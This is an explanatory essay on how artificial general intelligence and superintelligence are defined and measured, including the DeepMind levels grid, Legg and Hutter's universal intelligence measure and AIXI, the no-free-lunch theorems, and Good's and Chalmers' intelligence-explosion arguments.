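# Artificial superintelligence and general intelligence: how they differ, how they are linked, and whether capability gains spread across domains

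## What separates superintelligence from AGI and from narrow superhuman AI

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Narrow superhuman AI, which has existed for years, beats every human in one domain but has no use outside it. A domain is a family of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as mathematics, medicine or negotiation.

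Many researchers expect AGI to lead to ASI, and some expect it to do so quickly. Whether they are right depends largely on how gains in ability spread across domains. If an AI that gets better at mathematics also gets better at medicine and negotiation, one strong system could become strong at everything. Otherwise, the same progress might produce many specialized systems, each excellent in its own domain. Researchers use the term *transfer* for a change in ability in one domain caused by training in another, and it can be positive, zero or negative. These questions are hard to argue about without first defining AGI and ASI, and people define them in quite different ways.

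### Level and breadth

Someone who calls an AI "superhuman" may mean that it is extremely good at something or that it is good at many things. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates these two ideas and makes them the axes of a grid. *Performance*, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

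| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people doing piecework through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as of September 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent AGI": not yet achieved |
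| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | ASI: not yet achieved |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles cover only adults who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers rather than with everyone's. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive work but may be at expert or superhuman level on some of it.

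The chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, both sit at the bottom left of the grid. AlphaFold does its one task better than the world's top scientists, but neither system can do the other's task. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human sees at once that it is a draw, while Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out. Stockfish can therefore misjudge some positions that a person would read correctly, even though it is better than every human at winning games. An ASI could presumably have similar blind spots.

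A current frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, is much harder to place. Its developers first use *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. They usually then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The resulting model can draft a contract, write software and discuss a symptom, so it belongs in the right-hand column. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged such models competent at short essays and simple code but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics.

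That judgement has become outdated fastest in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, lists recent AI results, including a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and nearly a thousand Linux kernel vulnerabilities that an AI found and validated, with draft patches. On work like this, a model looks like a Level 5 system. But the rule about "most tasks" still applies, and the report describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to count as AGI. On this view, the frontier models of late 2026 have advanced beyond their 2023 description but still fall short of Level 2, because they fall below that level on too many ordinary tasks.

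That placement is a judgement, because no adequate *benchmark* (a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) exists to measure it. Morris and colleagues deliberately did not supply one. They expect the share of tasks that a general system must pass to be very high, though below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent, but they decline to name a figure. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

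*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making generality an explicit axis, but says the step from human percentiles to levels needs further specification. It also says that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision stay tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. This concern is fair, because that laboratory also builds some of the systems in the right-hand column.

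For anyone interested in how abilities spread, a more damaging criticism is that the grid has only two columns. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this makes breadth a yes-or-no property. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers graded levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that there are five levels, which depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. A system that goes from two domains to twenty has changed a great deal, but it may stay in the same cell of the grid by Morris and colleagues.

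### How the definitions of superintelligence changed

The idea is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). This definition sets both axes to their maximum, since it covers all intellectual activities and compares the machine with the cleverest person who might be found. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good inferred that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

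In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) slightly relaxed the breadth requirement but kept the required level of ability. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counts social skills and wisdom as fields alongside scientific creativity. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he denies that they are intellects and adds that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

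In the 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom went on to distinguish three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is strongest on tasks that split into parts.
- A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

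*Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, allows a group to count as superintelligent, but only if the group as a whole vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's corporations fail this test, as well as the earlier one.

The forms of superintelligence differ even on ordinary tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually do whatever the others can, because it could in time develop the technology for them, so they differ only in what they can do directly.

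Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture highly critical of the book, found this odd. He argued that speed cannot be sufficient for intelligence, since fast calculating machines have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He also argued that AI had improved through better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processors alone. The point about calculators is sound, but it doesn't undermine the definition, because a speed superintelligence has to run something as capable as a human mind. The doubt that one form would produce another is a stronger objection, because it concerns what very fast researchers would manage to invent, which a definition cannot settle.

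### A threshold with numbers in it

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete thresholds. They define AGI as a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo however well they perform. They treat intelligence as a continuum and borrow a theoretical measure, universal intelligence, that averages performance over all computable tasks. They also give a minimum that is easier to picture, which is that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

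Take the lowest reading of "tens of thousands", 10,000 people. The labour comes to

10,000 experts × 10 years = 100,000 expert-years,

or 2,500 careers of forty years each. That is the scale of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues add that the ASI would need less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. So it would have to do in about one year what took the group a decade, which is 100,000 expert-years of work per calendar year against the group's 10,000.

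The sum measures effort but is a poor measure of difficulty. Ten thousand people can map a genome faster than one person can, but they may do no better than their best member on a proof that requires a single insight. The definition allows for this by counting the best result the group could achieve, whether through an optimally sized team or one outstanding individual. The breadth requirement is harder to meet. An AI that solves a problem on which a field has been stuck for decades has arguably met the standard for that problem, but an ASI would have to meet it in nearly every field, including tax law and diplomacy as well as analysis.

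The comparison limits humans to 2010 technology because any standard of the form "better than humans" rises as human tools improve. People with textbooks, computers and search engines can do more than people without them. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then handing it the task. Limiting humans to 2010 technology and ten years rules this out.

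Genewein and colleagues also considered a standard that isn't tied to a date, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher if people can keep amplifying their own abilities with AI for a long time. They also thought it misleading, because people would still be needed to get outputs from an ASI that people find worthwhile.

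A definition of ASI needs a fixed human baseline so that people can tell in ten years whether anyone has reached ASI. For other purposes, the baseline should change as people's tools improve. Morris and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car. A regulator deciding whether to allow it on the road would learn little from comparing it with a person driving without modern safety aids, because many of the drivers it would replace have them.

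### Why the first AGI would not resemble a person

If a system improves faster in some domains than in others, as present models do, it becomes an AGI when enough of its lagging abilities reach the human median. By then its leading abilities will have been above the median for a long time, and some will exceed those of any human. The term "human-level" is therefore misleading, because it suggests something like a typical colleague. Genewein and colleagues likewise conclude that, because current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

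Some of AI's advantage over people does not come from skill in any domain. Language models can process several books in seconds. An operator can copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, run as many copies as the hardware allows, and pause and restart them. A system with these properties and the median person's judgement could do things the median person cannot, but it would not be an ASI, because a thousand copies of a mediocre chemist do not obviously add up to a great one. The step from AGI to ASI depends partly on how far numbers and speed can substitute for quality.

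### What the definitions leave open

Two people could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they compare it with different groups of humans. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI, "median human-level", with the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues, but Morris and colleagues use the median of *skilled* adults. The median adult cannot write a computer program or read an X-ray, so a system needs almost no ability to match the median human on such specialised tasks, but considerable ability to match the median programmer or radiologist.

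A system could also fall between the level of a typical human and that of all humans. For example, a system at expert level in every field but above it in none would have greater breadth than any living person. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their two definitions. The essay Keep the Future Human calls it "expert-competitive" general-purpose AI and reserves "superintelligence" for systems beyond that level.

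One way to decide which tasks count is to look at paid work. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues discuss among nine earlier definitions, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Wages provide a yardstick, but they leave out abilities that have no clear price. *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes that if we count replaced jobs, farm machinery may have reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to work on farms.

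Most definitions cover only cognitive tasks, but one of the tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required for it. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.

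Finally, it is unclear what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They set their threshold for ASI above the best human collectives partly to avoid having to separate individuals from groups. This convention works well enough, but it means that a large organisation of AI agents could meet the definition of ASI even if none of them were remarkable alone.

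### How people use the words in 2026

The label "AGI" can therefore refer to almost any cell in the right-hand column of the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGIs, reasoning that generality is what matters and that the models had enough of it. Morris and colleagues place that usage at Level 1 and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Level 4. One of the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reserves the term for AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which makes it another name for ASI. So people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree on the facts and differ only in their definitions.

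The case that AGI has already arrived is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023, because models now do original mathematics as well as write passable essays. But Genewein and colleagues still describe AGI as a future milestone. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told an interviewer in 2024, "I no longer think [AGI is] like a moment in time." He added that people would probably not agree even on the year.

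Some companies and departments are now named after the superintelligence they hope to build. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and investors valued it at $30 billion in February 2025, when it had no product. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

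## Whether one system can be good at every task

An ASI has to outperform people on virtually all cognitive tasks, and some researchers doubt that any single system could. They cite a theorem about averages over all possible problems, and argue that a specialist, which devotes all its resources to one task, will beat a generalist at that task.

If "every task" means every task that could exist, no system can be good at all of them, and a small example proves it. Suppose two environments each have two buttons and look identical at the start. In one, pressing the left button first brings full reward forever, and pressing the right button first brings nothing. In the other, the buttons are reversed. An agent has to press a button before it has learned anything, so whichever it picks, it fails in one of the environments. At best, a system can score well over many tasks taken together, and its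 score then depends on how much each task counts.

### A score over all computable environments

The best-known way to decide how much each task counts comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

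Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history of actions. A game of chess is an environment, and so is an exam.
- E is the set of all computable environments (those that a computer program could simulate) whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
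- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some fixed computer, the *reference machine*.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The agent does not know at the start which environment it faces and has to work this out from its observations and rewards, so a high score requires an ability to learn as well as existing skill. Each environment also rewards the agent differently, so the sum covers many different goals.

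The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter needed some unequal weighting because there are infinitely many environments. They chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

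Narrow superhuman systems score badly under this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, earns a very high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight. Elsewhere, Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter therefore ranked it below a crude program that keeps a table of the rewards from its past actions and usually repeats the best one. They were unsure where to rank people. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, so they thought people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

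### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the starting weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the weight of the rest.
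3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under the weighted hypotheses, and takes the first action of the best plan.

AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It tries something unfamiliar only if it expects the information to bring more reward later.

Nobody can build AIXI, because K is not computable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter programs and checking what they produce. Some of them run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. Even if K were known, planning over every possible future would take an impossible amount of computation. Some algorithms approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. The score cannot be computed exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of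 the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only "asymptotically computable", so a practical test has to estimate it. One way is to generate random programs, treat each as an environment and see how the agent does.

AIXI is best on average but can lose on particular tasks. Because it is a learning algorithm, Genewein and colleagues compare it with a method of training models rather than with a finished model such as ChatGPT. They accept that a more specialised method, such as training a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks. But if both have the same training data, AIXI is certain to overtake the specialised method eventually as the set of tasks broadens.

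Legg and Hutter also left computing resources out of their definition, reasoning that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. With unlimited computation, a single agent, AIXI, can be the best on average across all tasks. We can infer little from this about real systems, which all have limited computation.

### How the weights change the ranking

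A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine. For example, suppose there are only three environments, a coin game, a maze and a card game, and their shortest programs on machine A are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist scores 0.6 in each environment, while a specialist scores 1 in the coin game and 0 in the others. On machine B, the shortest program is three bits long for the coin game and one bit long for the card game, so their weights swap.

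| Reference machine | Weights (coin game, maze, card game) | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 | 1 × 1/8 = 0.125 |

The generalist scores slightly higher than the specialist on machine A and more than four times as high on machine B. If the generalist earned 0.55 in each environment, it would score about 0.481 on both machines, so the specialist would win on A and lose on B. The agents are the same on both machines, and the program lengths differ by only two bits.

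Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They had some reason for optimism, because a well-known theorem guarantees that switching machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This is enough for pure prediction, where a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

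No such guarantee exists for agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed reference machines that make AIXI behave absurdly. Their construction takes any computable way of behaving, however poor, and gives a large weight to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent sticks to that behavior but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. AIXI then never deviates unless its prospects are already very bad, so it never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck predicting only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing. A pure predictor would not get stuck, because it sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent never sees what its untried actions would have brought.

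With a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the original measure. For any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. They acknowledge that their machines are contrived, but nobody has found a natural machine to use as the standard. Requiring that two machines can translate each other's programs with little overhead does not help much, because someone still has to choose the initial machine.

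*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a partial remedy: making AIXI explore more. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, choosing more probable ones more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can free AIXI from a bad starting assumption, but the score still depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter also point out that one agent that explores more has to take actions even when it assigns a very high probability to their being extremely damaging or dangerous.

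Anyone who ranks real systems by generality must therefore say which tasks count. Genewein and colleagues suggest one could either limit the measure to tasks of present and future human interest or give those tasks more weight, though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which has the same form as Legg and Hutter's score but does not specify the weights. They warn that two systems can have equal averages even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones, so they want evaluators to report how success falls as difficulty rises.

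### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People who doubt that a general system is possible often cite a result that treats every problem as equally important. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. There is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible costs. A problem f assigns a cost to every candidate, and the theorem covers all the problems that one can make in this way. An algorithm a chooses each new candidate from what it has seen so far, and only new candidates count as tries. After m tries it has a list of costs, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

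Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every problem f

A search algorithm that makes a fixed number of tries on a problem obtains a list of costs. Over all problems together, any given list turns up equally often whichever algorithm does the searching. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list therefore has the same average for all algorithms. These include random search and an algorithm that looks for a low cost by always moving towards higher ones.

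With three candidates, each of which has a value of 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. An algorithm looking for a 0 finds one on its first try in four of them, whichever candidate it tries. In the other four, each untried candidate is a 0 in exactly two, so it makes no difference which one the algorithm tries next. After two tries, every algorithm has found a 0 in six of the eight problems.

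Wolpert had earlier proved similar results for algorithms that learn from examples. Every learner is right about unseen examples exactly half the time when its accuracy is averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes.

The no-free-lunch result is consistent with the claim that AIXI gets the best possible average, because the two averages use different weights. Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight than complicated ones, while the no-free-lunch average weights all problems equally, and nearly all of them are patternless. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 524,288 has a description that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. In a patternless problem, an algorithm can't use the cases it has seen to predict the others.

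The theorem is not an argument for specialists either. Averaged over all problems, weighted equally, a specialist performs the same as a generalist or blind guessing. It does better only on the problems that suit it, so anyone who argues for specialists has to say which problems will come up. The uniform average then no longer applies, and the argument depends on those problems.

### Whether real problems have something in common

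Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems tend to be simple in Kolmogorov's sense, and that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions. If so, one kind of learner could do well in many unrelated fields.

They first showed that trained networks can compress the labels of many real datasets well below their original length, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They then took a small network designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels are usually related, and trained it on tables of data such as advertising clicks and airline delays, with each row turned into a small picture. Although these pictures had no spatial structure for the network to use, it still predicted well on new cases. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the network's solution accounted for almost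 all of that success.

Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 number sequences that came from short or long arithmetic expressions, and the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the expression grew longer. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. This might only reflect the models' training text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random settings. These also produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

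In principle, even the choice of a specialised method can be automated, without a human expert to match methods to problems. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's accuracy on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about which built-in assumptions a learner should have.

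Wolpert anticipated part of this reply in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), which denies that the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets, and that showing that real problems are not equally likely does not by itself favour any algorithm. He gives the example of a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and then adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who adopts the best. Everyone prefers choosing the best method, but the preference rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to state formally.

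He is right that logic alone cannot justify a general learner. But Goldblum and colleagues show which kinds of problem are more common, and they find that neural networks favor the same kinds. Their evidence comes from datasets that people chose to collect, so it is good evidence about the kinds of problem that people want AI to solve, but it cannot guarantee anything about every future problem. They also do not claim that current networks can learn everything. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, and they fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

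### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of neural networks, said publicly that even people do not have general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The following February, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks on which their survival depended, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only in comparison with other humans.

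Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence is sound. Universal intelligence covers all computable environments, and nobody needs a system that can cope with all of them. But Goldfeder and colleagues report that he also argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, because the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. By this test, a laptop with unlimited storage would be general too, since it could run any program. When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean that a person can learn many different things in one lifetime from limited experience, and the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't show that.

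Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. This is true, but it counts all problems equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Most of the problems people cannot handle have no pattern, so a machine could learn them only by memorising the answers. The chess example is better, because chess has plenty of structure and people care about it. It shows that humans are far below the highest possible level at chess, but it is weaker evidence about their breadth, since Carlsen, unlike a chess engine, could have studied law instead.

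Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task falls towards zero. This would be decisive if each task needed a separate share, but a child who learns to read does not have to relearn it for history and chemistry. How much tasks have in common is an empirical question, and evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that it is a good deal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that tasks can also compete, so that training on one harms performance on another. They add that some large models already send each input to a specialised part of the network.

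Their strongest point is that, for a single task the developers know in advance, the best specialist must be at least as good as the best generalist built on the same budget, since its developers could always train the generalist and use it only for that task. The argument doesn't establish how large the advantage is, or whether it justifies building a separate system for every job. It is also of little use for tasks that nobody foresaw.

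Goldfeder and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all of them at once. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills, which is close to François Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency.

An SAI must be able to surpass people at everything they do, so the idea is about as broad as superintelligence, but an SAI may learn each task only when someone needs it. AlphaZero is a small-scale example. DeepMind used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, so the method was fairly general and each resulting player was a specialist. Much of the dispute goes away once the two sides say whether they are calling the learner general or what it produces.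 LeCun's side wants a general learner that produces specialists, while Hassabis was arguing that a brain is general because it can learn, whatever it has learned so far.

SAI also has a measurement problem. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But an average speed of learning also depends on which tasks are included, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Like Legg and Hutter, they have to choose how much each task counts.

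### General models against specialised systems

General models have overtaken specialists in some fields, so specialists do not always have a large advantage. OpenAI built o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers gave it hand-made strategies for producing and selecting answers. OpenAI's later o3 did better without those strategies. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models and attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering.

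Because o3 was also the newer and stronger model, a fairer test would have compared it with and without the hand-made strategies. The result does show that one generation of general progress improved performance more than the engineers' work on one contest. For weaker models, such work can still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The contest limits submissions, so their system generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn.

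In mathematics, too, general models did better than a specialised system and needed less help. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which specialised in writing proofs that a computer can check, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad together with a geometry program. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, working from the problems in ordinary English. This comparison is also imperfect, because the problems differ from year to year.

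Many people would see these cases as examples of the "bitter lesson", named in a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that methods that use growing computing power eventually tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but deny that it counts against specialised systems. They say developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins. This useful distinction affects what each case shows. The strategies in o1-ioi were human knowledge about a contest, so their defeat supports Sutton but provides little evidence about specialisation. AlphaProof learned largely from its own attempts at proofs and still lost its lead to broader models, which is some evidence against specialisation itself, at least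 in mathematics.

Genewein and colleagues argue that the lesson has a limit, because more computation does not help much if a system searches by brute force, which fails even in chess. The large gains have come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate how promising a position is. Some of what makes search efficient is specific to one field, so specialist systems could still have an advantage there.

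Since then, AI has gone well beyond contest problems. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list systems whose developers kept the model general and specialised the procedure around it. One evolves faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, and another holds tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

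Specialist systems still lead where the task is fixed and the best method has little to do with language. Stockfish remains the standard for playing chess, and AlphaFold for predicting a protein's shape. Chess has exact rules, so an engine can check enormous numbers of positions. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. A specialist system can also need far less computing power, and Stockfish plays above world-champion strength on a phone.

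A general system can benefit from such programs without matching them. A language model that can run Stockfish can play chess as well as Stockfish. If it could also train a new specialist for each unfamiliar task, it would come close to what Goldfeder and colleagues call SAI, and most people would probably call it general.

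## Why general intelligence is said to lead to superintelligence

The best-known argument that AGI will lead to ASI starts from skill at AI research, which a system that could train a new specialist for any task would have. An AI that is good at building AI can help build a better one, which can help build a better one still. I. J. Good published this argument in 1965. Later writers stated its premises more clearly, showing where it depends on abilities spreading across domains.

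### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good reasons roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The machines it designs could do the same in turn, so intelligence would "explode" and leave people far behind.

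The first step is a definition, and the third follows from the first two. The fourth needs a further argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *The Singularity* (2010): if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself.

Good's machine is general by definition, because he defines it as better than people at everything. But his argument uses only its skill at design. A machine that was bad at law and poetry could start the same loop if it was better than people at designing machines. Good's definition makes it easy to miss the separate question of whether that machine's successors would be good at anything else.

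Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to quotations collected by organism.earth. He thought that people would not have to invent anything else after it, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it (quoted in Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014).

### From human level to far above it

Chalmers splits the route to superintelligence into three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human in intelligence as that person is above a mouse.

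1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Soon after" means within decades. All three premises assume that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle keeps people or machines from using their ability to build AI.

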